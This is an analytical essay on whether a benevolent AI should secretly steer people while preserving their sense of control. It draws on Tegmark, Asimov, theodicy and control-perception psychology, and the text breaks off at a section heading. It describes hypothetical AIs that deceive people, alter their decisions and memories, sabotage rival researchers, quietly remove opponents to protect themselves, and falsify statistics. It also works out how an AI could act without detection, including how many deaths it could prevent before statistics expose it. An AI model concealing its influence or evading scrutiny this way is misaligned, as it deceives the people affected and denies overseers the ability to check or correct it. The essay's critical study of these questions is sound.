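# Benevolent AI that acts in secret: should people's sense of control be preserved by hiding AI influence?

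## The scenario of a hidden benevolent AI

A hidden benevolent AI is a hypothetical AI that improves people's lives while hiding its existence or its influence from them. Writers who describe one usually say it hides because people live better when they feel that their own choices shape what happens to them, and would lose that feeling if they learned how much of their good fortune came from a machine. Nobody knows how to build such a system. The thought experiment bears on questions older than computers: when paternalism (interfering with a person without their consent, for their own good) is acceptable, what counts as manipulation, and whether someone can be free under a power they know nothing about.

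In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark sketched twelve scenarios that could follow the race to build human-level AI. Several involve a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the scenario he calls the protector god, the superintelligence cares for humanity in secret.

### The protector god

The AI in Tegmark's scenario has near-total knowledge and power. It tries to make people as happy as it can, but it may intervene only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own destiny. It also hides well enough that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark expects the scenario to appeal to people partly because it resembles what monotheists already believe in or hope for.

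The interventions he has in mind look like ordinary luck, so people see the results without knowing that the AI caused them. If the AI had existed in the 1930s, it might have given Hitler a stroke once it understood his intentions. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that everyone would attribute to chance. It could also give people ideas for useful technologies in their sleep, so that an inventor wakes up with what feels like her own insight.

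Tegmark explains how a world that had built a superintelligence could come to doubt that one exists by returning to a story from earlier in the book, about a fictional team (the Omegas) who build a superintelligence named Prometheus. In one continuation, they hand control over to Prometheus, which eventually goes into hiding and erases people's knowledge that it exists. This erasure seems to deserve more space than Tegmark gives it, because tampering with everybody's memory is hard to count among the "unnoticeably small nudges" that make up the rest of the AI's work. Afterwards, hiding gets easier because more advanced technology is easier to disguise. Tegmark's example is the film *Transcendence*, where nanomachines are virtually everywhere and have become part of the natural world.

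### What the hiding adds

Comparing the protector god with the benevolent dictator, another of the twelve scenarios, shows most clearly why the AI hides. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a cheat sheet that the Future of Life Institute published alongside the book, everybody knows that the dictator runs society, while the protector god keeps out of sight.

The AI dictator has ended poverty, disease and almost all crime. Everyone wears a bracelet through which it can watch, punish, sedate or execute them. It has divided the Earth into sectors for pursuits such as learning, art, parties and various religions, and people can move between them. Most people approve, but Tegmark still expects two kinds of complaint. Some people want more say in how their society runs, but keep quiet because challenging the machine would be suicidal. Others have everything they ask for and find their lives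 pleasant but meaningless. They can climb rocks or rediscover physics, but they know this is only entertainment, since the AI has already done the physics and will provide any invention on request.

The protector god is Tegmark's remedy for the meaninglessness. He puts the difference in terms of the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs: the dictator does a flawless job on food, shelter, safety and pleasure, while the protector god aims at the sense that life has meaning and purpose. (Later in the chapter he has the dictator aiming at education and fun, so the ranking probably shouldn't carry much weight.)

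The protector god, like the dictator, has already made the discoveries in physics that humans are still working toward. A human physicist in its world is as far behind the AI as one under the dictator, but she doesn't know it. In this respect, hiding the AI changes only what she believes about her position.

The protector god can't hand over finished inventions without revealing itself, so people have to work them out with the help of hints. If nobody looks for a cure, there may not be one. Secrecy therefore restores some real stakes to human effort, because the AI has to withhold help to stay hidden.

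Comparing the protector god with the dictator is also a poor way to judge secrecy, because the two scenarios differ in more than what people know. The dictator enforces strict rules and kills some of the people who break them, while the protector god mostly lets people make their own decisions. A reader who prefers the protector god may therefore be objecting to the dictator's bracelets rather than favoring secrecy. A better comparison is the "Nanny AI" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed, which Tegmark says in passing is similar to the protector god apart from the hiding. Those two differ roughly only in what people know, so a case for secrecy has to show that the hidden version is better than the open one.

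The dictator's knowledge sector offers an open counterpart to the ideas delivered in sleep. There, a person may choose not to hear certain beautiful insights and have the AI lead them close enough to make the discovery themselves. They get the joy of finding something out, and the AI holds something back, much as the protector god does, but at their request.

Tegmark acknowledges that hiding has drawbacks. The protector god lets some preventable suffering happen, because preventing all of it would make its existence too obvious. He compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers know in advance of German submarine attacks but act on only a fraction of them to protect their secret. People also get much worse technology than the AI could supply, since they can have only what humans can reinvent and understand, and the AI may slow human progress further to keep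 a large enough lead to stay undetected. Finally, some religious people may object to a machine that tries to outdo their god in goodness, or that interferes with a divine plan in which humans are supposed to do good out of personal choice.

The suffering leads Tegmark to the problem of theodicy, the question of why a good god would allow any. Some religious scholars have answered that God wants to leave people some freedom. In the AI version, Tegmark writes, the answer is that "perceived freedom makes humans happier overall". The theologians' answer treats freedom as worth having even if it allows some pain, while Tegmark's AI values the feeling of freedom because it makes people happier. Secrecy is then justified only if the happiness people get from feeling in control outweighs the suffering the AI could have stopped and the technology it held back. Tegmark stipulates that it does, without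 arguing for it. His list of drawbacks also omits the complaint that many people would make first, that the AI is deceiving them.

### Existence, acts and aims

An AI can hide that it exists, what it does, or what it is trying to achieve. These are separate kinds of secrecy, and arguments go wrong when they switch from one to another.

Tegmark uses the Gatekeeper scenario as a stepping stone to the protector god. The Gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. He imagines a public controversy over whether to build it, so people know that it exists and what it is for, but they can't see its work. It might begin by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination. If researchers pursued a rival superintelligence anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, then sabotage them, for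 instance by discreetly erasing their memories of their progress. Even a researcher who knew all about the Gatekeeper couldn't tell whether it had caused a dead end in her work.

Isaac Asimov described a more ambitious version in "The Evitable Conflict", a story that Telltale Books dates to the June 1950 issue of *Astounding*. Four giant computers called the Machines run Earth's economy, one for each region. Everyone knows this, and nearly everyone is glad of it because famine, unemployment and war are gone. Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain does badly. Stephen Byerley, the official who coordinates the regions, asks one of the Machines about the steel and gets the reply "The matter admits of no explanation." He finds that members of an anti-Machine society turn up in case after case, suspects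 them of deliberately ignoring the Machines' instructions, and plans to outlaw the group.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him he has it backwards. The Machines must not harm humanity or allow it to come to harm. Losing the Machines would harm humanity, so they are protecting themselves by quietly arranging small failures that ease their opponents out of important jobs. They do this gently. One man loses his factory but finds work as an engineer in the plant that replaced it.

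Calvin gives two reasons for the Machines' silence. The first is that the truth might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, which is close to Tegmark's motive. The second is that the Machines may be steering civilisation towards a form that people would resist if they knew about it. Avoiding resistance is a different motive, and a bad ruler has it as much as a good one. Calvin admits that her account is a guess, though one based on a lifetime's experience with robots. Byerley asks how anyone could take a chance on her being right, and she gives him no way to check. To him, a benevolent conspiracy would look much the same as a machine that had started to serve some other purpose.

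Tegmark raises the problem of hidden aims in a different scenario, where lovable robot children gradually replace humanity. He asks how the last humans could be sure that the robots weren't tricking them, given that a superhuman AI with almost any goals could make people like it and believe it shared their values. He doesn't raise this worry about the protector god, but it applies there at least as strongly, since people who don't know an AI exists can't ask what its goals are. Tegmark tells his readers that the protector god is benevolent, but the people living under it have nobody to tell them.

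| Scenario | Do people know it exists? | Do they know which acts are its own? | Do they know what it aims at? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Mostly | Broadly |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Asimov's Machines | Yes | No | In part |
| Protector god | Many doubt it | No | No |

### Feeling in control and being in control

A person's sense of control is her feeling or belief that her choices shape what happens to her. Her actual control is the degree to which they do. A rough test for actual control is to ask whether anything would have turned out differently if she had chosen differently. A person can have either one without the other. Suppose a child is learning to ride a bicycle while her father runs behind, holding the saddle. If she thinks he has let go when he hasn't, she feels in control of a bicycle that would stay upright whatever she did. If he has let go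 and she thinks he is still holding on, she is balancing by herself but doesn't feel that she is.

Asimov's story contains an extreme case of the first situation. Byerley assumes that people can at least disobey the Machines, but Calvin explains why their disobedience doesn't change the result. Whenever an executive departs from the instructions, the Machine uses the departure as data for the next problem. It works out how far he tends to stray and in which direction, then biases its next answer to compensate, so that his disobedience produces the result it was aiming for. The executive is certain that he is rebelling and feels as much in control as anyone, but if Calvin is right, he has no control over the result.

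*Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a post that was on the discussion forum LessWrong by April 2022, extends this to everybody. The post is tentative, and its author labels it "confused", but it puts the position more starkly than Tegmark does. In one of the two futures it describes, a superintelligence understands and predicts people better than they do themselves and can bring about whatever outcome it wants, so any control they seem to have is an illusion. Its builders could still give it the goal of leaving the experience of free will intact. It would then keep putting people in situations that call for deliberate decisions, even though the choice and the outcome would both be in some sense fake. Humans would have lost real power over the future when the first superintelligence was switched on.

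The other future keeps humans sovereign by restricting the AI or by shielding human decision-making from its influence. Several commenters thought the choice between the two futures left something out. One proposed an AI whose goal is to give people as much *actual* control as possible. It could manipulate them, but its designers have made it not want to. The author replied that it was unclear what such a goal could mean if the AI were clever enough to get people to ask for anything without coercing them.

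The reply has some force, but the argument for the first future also confuses predicting a choice with arranging it. Close friends can often predict each other's restaurant orders without taking away any control over what to order. As the same commenter pointed out, in a deterministic universe all choices are already fixed in a technical sense, with or without an AI. People lose actual control when an AI picks the inputs to their decisions to get the output it prefers. Another commenter imagined an extreme case, in which an AI cares so much about tiny improvements that it arranges for someone to sip a glass of water at 10:04:22 rather than three seconds later. Most conceivable AIs would leave people more freedom than that, and how much would depend on the AI's goals as well as its intelligence.

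Tegmark's protector god leaves people a good deal of control. It mostly lets them make their own decisions, so they still choose whom they marry and perhaps which government they get, but it won't allow an accidental nuclear war. The God Machine, imagined by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, would leave people even more control. It changes a person's mind, without the person noticing, just before they would commit a grave crime. How much control people keep doesn't depend on secrecy, since an AI could take over most decisions openly or very few secretly.

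One defence of a hidden benevolent AI is that people have little control to lose. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers that it never had one, having always been at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war. A LessWrong commenter made the same point about politics, and argued that either an AI or some flawed group of officials will make the big decisions, that the commenter won't be making them either way, and that the AI would at least make good ones. This argument has some merit, but Asimov's Machines, unlike a storm, study the people who are trying to avoid them and adjust to what those people do.

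But suppose the defender is right about all of this, and the AI really is benevolent. If its help is real and feeling in control is good for people, what is wrong with hiding the AI's role?

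## How an AI could help people without being noticed

Whether an AI should hide its influence depends partly on what it has to do to stay hidden. Most people would forgive someone for not mentioning a favour, but not for altering their memory to hide it.

An AI that helps in secret has to get through four steps:

1. It predicts what a person will do.
2. It chooses where to intervene: in the person's surroundings, in the information that reaches them, in their motives, or in the decision itself.
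3. It leaves behind a cause that looks ordinary.
4. If anyone starts asking questions, it deals with them by silence, evasion, lies or altered memory.

### A man about to drive drunk

Suppose a man leaves a bar at midnight, too drunk to drive, and heads for his car. An AI with access to his phone and the bar's till predicts that he will drive home. If it had predicted this at lunchtime, it could have arranged for a friend to offer him a lift, but by midnight only less subtle options remain. The prediction may also be wrong, as he might just be getting his coat. A hidden AI can't ask him without revealing itself, so it has to act on its guess.

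The AI could change a man's surroundings by draining his car's battery, so that he takes a taxi. He would know that he meant to drive and couldn't, so the AI would have to hide that it caused the failure. The evidence would still be there when a mechanic looked at the car in the morning. An old battery failing on a cold night would seem natural, but the failure would be harder to explain if the battery was new or died every Friday.

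The AI could instead influence what information he gets. His phone shows that police are stopping cars on his route, and he decides that driving isn't worth the risk. He feels that he got a bit lucky and then made a sensible choice. If the police really are there, he is mostly right, and the AI has to hide only why the notice reached him at that moment. If they aren't, the AI also has to hide that the notice was false, which any friend who drives home the same way could reveal.

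An AI could also keep a man from driving home after a few beers on Friday nights by changing his motives, though this takes longer. Over several months it could fill his news feed with stories about the victims of drunk drivers, until the thought of driving after drinking makes him uneasy. He would probably say that he has grown more careful with age. This method leaves no broken part for a mechanic to find, so the AI has to hide only the source of his unease. But it can't be sure that the effect will be limited to Friday nights, and he might also stop driving his daughter home from evening practice.

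Finally, the AI could change his decision as he reaches for the keys, much as the God Machine does with people about to commit grave crimes. He puts the keys away and says, sincerely, that he thought better of it. Nothing odd has happened outside his head, but the AI has to conceal that the change of mind wasn't his own, which is probably the last thing he would suspect. In *The Problem of Evil*, the philosopher of religion Hick (1963) described a similar case, in which a patient acts on a hypnotist's earlier suggestions. The patient seems free, even to himself, but the hypnotist has already settled what he will want. Hick concluded that the patient isn't a free agent in relation to the hypnotist.

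The AI's influence gets easier to hide as it moves from the man's car towards his decision, because fewer outsiders could notice anything. His mistake also gets more personal, because he is wrong about himself rather than about a car with a battery problem. An AI that cared only about staying hidden would therefore tend to prefer the methods that people would probably resent most.

Suppose the AI drained the battery and the man gets suspicious. Silence is enough as long as nobody asks the AI anything, and people who don't believe it exists won't. But he might ask the assistant built into his car, and the hidden AI might be running that too. His curiosity could then push the AI from silence towards worse options. It could evade the question by explaining how cold weather affects batteries, which is true but irrelevant. It could lie and record in the car's log a fault that never occurred. Or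 it could erase his memory of the evening, as Prometheus erased everyone's knowledge of its existence.

### What current systems can do

Software already does modest versions of the first two steps. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the way a choice is set up, or its "choice architecture", affects what people choose. In a cafeteria, for instance, people tend to take whatever sits at eye level. In *Invisible Influence* (2019), Susser asked what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. Websites and apps already did the equivalent, using data about each person to decide which options to show and how to present them. Susser called these personalized arrangements "adaptive choice architectures".

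Susser argues that people don't notice the influence because they are used to the technology. Someone hammering a nail thinks about the nail, and about the hammer only when it fails. In the same way, people using a familiar app focus on what they are doing rather than on the app. One of his examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When it detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the drop next to a list of healthy work habits. One item on the list was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep program. Another example is Uber, which in October 2015 stopped showing drivers the exact extra pay on offer in busy areas but kept the coloured map they had learned to follow.

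Everyone knew that Garmin and Uber existed, so their influence was much less hidden than the protector god's. Both companies also pursued their own interests. In a footnote, Susser suggests that hidden influence for a person's own good is arguably wrong too, but he doesn't pursue the question.

A hidden helper would also benefit from knowing why people do things. A cheap taxi will stop the man from driving home if he drives because he can't afford a taxi, but not if he doesn't want his neighbours to notice that he left the car at the bar. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers motives from ordinary computer use. It takes screenshots for several days and writes factual descriptions of what the person did. A language model then looks for descriptions that repeat or conflict and proposes motives that would explain them, first within each day and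 then across days. One participant knew that he checked his Instagram likes, his ranking in competitive coding and his peers' salaries. The system inferred from these habits together that he often judges himself by external measures.

Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. The system's inferences averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who the person was, compared with −0.37 for an earlier method that stays closer to observed facts. The inferences scored slightly lower on accuracy (1.30 against 1.72), but that difference could be due to chance. Another 12 people rated actions that an AI agent offered to take for them. Offers based on the inferred motives scored higher for meeting underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and the same for immediate usefulness. The agent was less good at carrying out the actions, completing 72% of those it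 attempted, and people rated the quality between "somewhat poorly" and neutral.

These samples are small, and the study didn't test whether the descriptions predicted what people did next, which would be stronger evidence than people agreeing with them. So it shows that software can form plausible theories about people's motives from a few days of data. The system also mistook the time one participant spent cooking with friends for a harmful distraction from his research, and he briefly wondered whether he had a problem. He could reject the theory because the researchers showed it to him. A hidden helper with the same theory might have arranged for his friends to be busy. Zhao and colleagues list persuasion and paternalism among the risks of their method, and recommend explicit consent and openness about how the inferences shape what a system does, neither of which a hidden AI can offer.

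### How much help can stay hidden

An AI that helps a whole country may also be noticed because events that look ordinary individually can look unusual together.

In 1872 the statistician Francis Galton used group statistics to look for a different kind of hidden helper. In *Statistical Inquiries into the Efficacy of Prayer*, he asked whether people who pray get what they want more often than similar people who don't, leaving aside how prayer might work. British congregations prayed every Sunday for the royal family's health, so he compared the lifespans of royalty with those of clergy, lawyers, doctors and gentry. He found that sovereigns had the shortest lives of all the affluent groups, according to Futility Closet's *The Power of Prayer* (2016).

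The same method could expose a benevolent AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a country averages 40,000 accidental deaths a year, that the deaths are independent of each other, and that the total varies only by chance. The standard deviation (the usual measure of how far a figure strays from its average) is then the square root of 40,000, or 200. An AI that prevents 400 deaths in a year, or 1%, pushes the total two standard deviations below the average. Chance alone would produce a total that low in about one year in 44, so a single low year proves little, but it is enough to make a careful statistician curious.

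The longer the records run, the fewer deaths the AI can prevent each year without being noticed. Over 25 years, the country's expected deaths total a million, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so a shortfall of 2,000 stands out. That is only 80 a year, or 0.2% of deaths. In general, with N expected deaths a year and T years of records, an AI that prevents the same number every year reaches two standard deviations when that number is 2√(N/T). The total it can save therefore grows only with the square root of time. In a century it could save 4,000 people, twice as many as in 25 years.

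The AI can't freely choose whom to save, either. If 1,000 of the 40,000 people who die each year are children, it can save only about 12 children a year over the same 25 years without being noticed. Saving 80 a year would barely show in the national total, but anyone who looked at the figures for children would notice something strange.

All of this assumes that people know how many deaths to expect without the AI. If it had been at work since before records began, its help would already be part of the average. Galton acknowledged a version of this problem. Futility Closet quotes him as allowing that royal life might naturally be even more deadly than the figures showed, with prayer partly offsetting the danger, though he thought this "very questionable". An AI built this century would find it harder to hide this way, because the country has records from before it existed.

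The calculation also assumes that nothing else explains the drop. The Spectator, replying to Galton in August 1872, attributed the early deaths of sovereigns to a probable family tendency, and people can usually attribute a fall in road deaths to something like better brakes. The calculation further assumes that death tolls vary only by chance, but they also change with things like the weather and the economy. If these typically shifted the total by 3%, independently from year to year, the limit over 25 years would rise from 80 to about 490 a year. The 0.2% limit therefore applies to unusually clean data, and a hidden AI could probably exceed it without being noticed, though it still couldn't abolish accidents without people wondering why.

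An AI that wants to save more people can try to change what people conclude from the figures. It could add fictitious deaths to the register, so that the total stays near 40,000 while fewer people die. Or it could leave the register alone and persuade researchers to credit a safety campaign that did nothing. Either way, it has to falsify more as it saves more lives. It has also moved from silence to deception, because it is giving people false beliefs to avoid being found.

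Secretly helping people invent things would distort public knowledge less than other hidden help. If the AI gives an engineer the idea for a better airbag, deaths fall and people correctly credit the airbag, although the engineer is wrong about where her idea came from. The same is true of better rules, such as a well-designed traffic law. This may be the most a hidden AI could do without corrupting what a society knows about itself, but it is slow and can't help someone in immediate danger.

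### The suffering it has to allow

With the illustrative figures, an AI that stays within the limit for 25 years saves 2,000 people and lets 998,000 die. It could perhaps have saved any one of them by causing a flat battery, but it couldn't have saved most of them and stayed hidden.

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about a similar tradeoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* describes Travis Dumsday's argument that if God has a good reason to let some people go without believing in him, he also has a reason not to systematically prevent or undo the effects of wrongdoing, because doing so would make his existence too clear. Staying hidden would then mean allowing some suffering, and philosophers disagree about what could justify that.

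Hick thinks the world is suited to "soul-making", in which people develop morally by dealing with real difficulties, and he denies that it is meant to be comfortable. He imagines a world without suffering, where a murderer's knife would turn to paper and "the reckless driver would never meet with disaster". Nature would have to work by "special providences", with gravity operating on some occasions and not others, so there could be no science. Courage and generosity would have no point, because nobody would be in danger or need.

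Hick also thinks that God keeps an "epistemic distance" from people. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy*, an essay critical of Hick, takes this to mean that the world doesn't make God's existence obvious, so people have to make an effort to find him. Dougherty and Parker (2015), in *Hiddenness of God*, report a related argument that people who were certain God was watching them might not act from the best motives. A man who leaves his car at the bar because an AI is watching seems to deserve less credit than one who does it to protect other people on the road.

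Hick's defence depends on real dangers, and the AI's purpose is to remove some of them, so the defence suits the protector god less well than it might seem. An AI that saves 80 people a year hardly changes Hick's world, for better or worse. The more it does, the closer that world comes to the world of special providences, although people there could still be brave because they would still believe in the danger. If the AI works by altering decisions, Hick's objection about the hypnotist applies directly.

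In *Divine Hiddenness*, the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg argues that a perfectly loving God wouldn't hide at all, because perfect love is always open to a relationship with the person loved. Such a God would ensure that anyone capable of a conscious relationship with him, and not resisting it, could have one. That relationship requires believing that God exists. If this God existed, then, everyone who was capable and not resisting would believe in him, but many such people don't. Schellenberg thinks an inner experience of God's presence, suited to each person, would be enough, without any spectacular sign.

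Critics dispute the first step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that perfect love might resemble a benevolent surgeon's love for her patient more than a mother's love for her child, and a surgeon can do her patients a lot of good without getting to know them. This seems to fit the protector god, which wants people to be happy but doesn't appear to want their company. So Schellenberg's main argument doesn't show that a benevolent AI would reveal itself.

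*An epistemically distant God?*, a critique of Hick, argues that if God's reasons for allowing suffering are beyond human understanding, a loving God might be expected at least to make his existence or love clear enough for people to know that there is a reason. This argument doesn't depend on any premise about relationships. Someone who has lost a son to a drunk driver might want the same assurance from a hidden AI. But the AI's reason would be that saving the son risked exposing it, which seems unlikely to comfort anyone.

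Schellenberg's answer to Hick and others who defend God's hiding also applies to the AI. They argue that hiding makes certain goods possible, such as courage or the search for truth. He replies that people could have goods of the same kind within an open relationship with God. For instance, believers can go through a "dark night of the soul" in which God seems to withdraw, and this experience may do for them much of what doubt is supposed to do. A defender of the protector god therefore has to show that feeling in control does people a great deal of good, and that they couldn't keep enough of that feeling if they knew about the AI.

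## What the feeling of control does for people

Tegmark's AI hides on the theory that people are happier when they feel in control, even if the feeling is partly false. The psychologists Perlmuter and Monty reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s after reviewing experiments on humans and animals, writing that "the mere illusion of control" improves performance in various situations. Testing this claim requires changing how much control people think they have without changing how much they actually have. Few of the famous studies do this cleanly, and the best-known one, set in a nursing home, did not separate the two.

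### Noise, shocks and heat

*Urban Stress* (1972), by the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer, describes experiments in which students worked on simple tasks while bursts of noise at about 108 decibels came at irregular intervals. The experimenter gave some students a switch, told them it would end the noise, and asked them not to use it unless they really had to. Hardly anyone used it, so both groups heard the same noise. Afterwards, the students who'd had the switch worked longer on unsolvable puzzles and caught more errors in a proofreading task.

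Glass and Singer changed what the students believed about the noise without changing the noise, but the belief wasn't clearly false. Someone with a working switch can stop the noise, so she has control even if she never uses it. A true belief may have reassured these students, in which case the result supports giving people an off switch more than it supports deceiving them.

James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel (1970) tested a situation closer to the protector god's. They gave volunteers a series of six-second electric shocks and had them press a switch in response to each one. Then they told half the volunteers that reacting fast enough would shorten the remaining shocks, and told the other half only that the remaining shocks would be shorter. Everyone got three-second shocks from then on, however fast they reacted. The volunteers who thought they were earning the shorter shocks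 showed less stress, measured by changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. Nobody had any actual control, so the experiment varied only felt control, and the false belief helped, at least for the length of a laboratory session.

Some of the benefit in studies like these may come from predictability, since people who control an event usually also know when it will happen. *Effects of Unpredictability and Uncontrollability in the Induction of Learned Helplessness*, a thesis on noise, separated the two. People who could neither control nor predict the noise did worse on later tasks than people who had heard none, but people who could either control or predict it did not. Lack of control mattered more than lack of warning, but a warning, which can be given without deceiving anyone, was enough to prevent the harm.

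Feeling in control can also make a bad result feel worse. In *Doubling Your Payoff*, researchers applied painful heat to people and spun a wheel of fortune to determine whether it eased. On some trials people picked a colour before the spin, though this gave them no obvious influence over where the wheel stopped. When they won relief, they rated the heat as slightly less intense than when they got the same relief without a choice (0.23 standard deviations). When the wheel stopped on a colour they hadn't been able to pick, and the heat stayed the same, they rated it as much more intense than on trials without a choice (1.13 standard deviations). *Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief* found the same pattern in 28 people, but both effects were small (0.16 for winning and 0.27 for losing).

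This is a problem for the protector god, which lets many bad things happen to people who think they run their own lives. A mother who believes her choices decide how her son's life goes may blame herself for a crash that the AI chose not to prevent. Grief is very different from heat on the skin, so this is only a guess, but self-blame may be a drawback of feeling in control that Tegmark doesn't list.

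Outside the laboratory, *Human response to environmental noise* surveyed 1,015 people about aircraft noise. Their sense of control over the noise predicted some of its effects on them better than the noise level did. But the survey didn't change how much control people had or felt they had, so people may feel more in control of the noise because it bothers them less.

### The nursing homes

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, describes an experiment on two floors of a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93% of the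 fourth-floor group had improved, against 21% of the second-floor group. The World Database of Happiness, which catalogues research on wellbeing, lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51% for the study.

Eighteen months after the talks, Rodin and Langer (1977) found that 7 of 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the second floor. This result made the study famous. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) described the study as "taught in nearly every introductory psychology course in the country".

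The researchers later published a correction, which received much less attention. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) found that it lowered the test statistic for the deaths from 3.14 to 1.74. The corrected p-value was .0818, so a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the talks had no effect. Green also ran a more common test on the raw counts and again found no significant difference. The death rate was about 15% on one floor and 30% on the other, but there were too few deaths to tell whether the talks affected mortality.

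The study's design is a more basic problem than the small number of deaths. Each talk went to a whole floor, so any other difference between the floors, such as a kinder nurse, could have produced the same result. The fourth-floor residents also got real choices, so the study varied felt and actual control together. A later trial, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, had 14 residents in each group and again combined a talk about personal control with real opportunities to exercise it. Neither study can show what feeling in control would have done without the choices.

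The second-floor residents seem to have done worse after hearing that a kindly authority would take care of them, which is roughly what people would learn if the protector god revealed itself. A defender of secrecy might find more support in this result, but those residents also had fewer decisions to make, and an AI could reveal itself without taking any decisions away.

Richard Schulz (1976) arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted, some only knew the schedule in advance, some got visits without warning, and some got none. Those who knew the schedule benefited about as much as those who controlled it. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) followed the residents for up to 42 months after the visits ended. Those who had chosen or known the schedule had declined in health and zest for life, while the others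 had not.

The groups had only about ten people each, so the decline could be partly chance. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that their residents' improvement had depended on the visitors and was lost when the visitors left, whereas Langer and Rodin's residents had learned to credit themselves. If that is right, a hidden AI has a reason to let people take the credit, but people could end up worse off if the AI stopped helping or if they found out that it had helped them.

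### How psychologists measure it

The simplest way to measure the feeling of control is with a questionnaire. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of writing with AI, asked people to rate the statement "I felt in control during the writing process" from 1 to 7. Such ratings are easy to collect, but a single one can miss that someone felt in control of the idea and not of the result. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asked separately about control over the idea, style, process and finished work.

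A judgment of agency is narrower, since the researcher asks people how far they caused a particular event. Both methods rely on what people conclude when they look back, and those conclusions can be wrong.

Intentional binding is the tendency to perceive the time between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. Researchers use it to try to measure people's sense of control without asking them about it directly. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a beep a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. Researchers treat an underestimate as a sign that the participant felt responsible for the beep.

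Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) found in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that the timing measure and people's explicit judgments can disagree about the same event. In their second experiment, 47 people played a game by giving instructions to a computer. A key press made the computer say "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen then moved that way. People underestimated the delay before the voice by about 42 milliseconds, after adjustment for its true length, but they didn't underestimate the delay before the ghost moved. By the timing measure, they felt responsible for the computer's reply but not for the ghost's movement. When asked, though, they said they had largely caused the movement if they had picked the direction, and mostly denied it if the computer had picked at random. Their explicit judgments changed with how much control they actually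 had, but the timing measure didn't.

Toida (2026) points out in *Forced Yet Free* that intentional binding also occurs when a machine causes the effect, and that it isn't always stronger for voluntary movements than for passive ones. His larger objection is that intentional binding concerns the link between an act and its outcome, not whether the choice was the person's own. He gives the example of forcing, in which a magician steers a spectator to a particular card and the spectator still feels that she chose freely.

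The drunk man whose mind the AI changes is in the spectator's position. He could score as fully in control on all of these measures, so a high score doesn't rule out that kind of influence.

### How far people can be wrong

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Langer reported selling one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one the seller handed them. When later asked their price for selling the ticket, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Picking gave them no control over the outcome, since every ticket had the same chance of winning.

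Asking a high price for a lottery ticket she picked herself doesn't prove that someone feels in control, because she might just expect to regret selling it if it wins. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. Choosing rarely made people think they were more likely to win unless it really did improve their chances. When it seemed to, it was because some people already believed the options weren't equally good.

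People can also be fairly good at telling how much control they have. When Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979) varied people's actual control over a light from none to 75%, those with more control perceived more. A hidden AI could mislead people who test their control this way, but it would have to keep making their efforts seem to work.

Choice blindness seems to be much stronger evidence that people can be fooled. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People spotted the switch at once in 13% of 354 trials, and in no more than 26% even counting those who mentioned it afterwards. Some justified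 their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident and detailed as those for real choices. The trick took away people's control over the outcome, but most apparently still felt they had chosen.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. They tested 41 people on a computer version with 328 switched photographs. Participants objected at once in 56.4% of trials. After the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs, the total rose to 92.1%. Participants wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswitched pairs, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened at switches they let pass without comment, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised.

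This doesn't show that Johansson's participants noticed too. A skilled card trick is more convincing than a wrong picture on a screen, and Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people were afraid to speak up. But it makes the 13% a poor estimate of how often people really notice. Other studies also find a large gap between what people say immediately and what they report later. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people detected 18.9% of the switches at once and 60.9% eventually.

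Grassi's results are only partly bad news for a hidden AI. Ten of the 41 people never objected to the wrong pictures during the experiment, and nine of those ten said they had thought the pictures were part of it. Others assumed they had pressed the wrong key. An AI might stay hidden even if people noticed its effects fairly often, as long as they explained them away. But people would probably try harder to explain a strange event in their own lives than a wrong photograph.

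### When people know that an AI is helping

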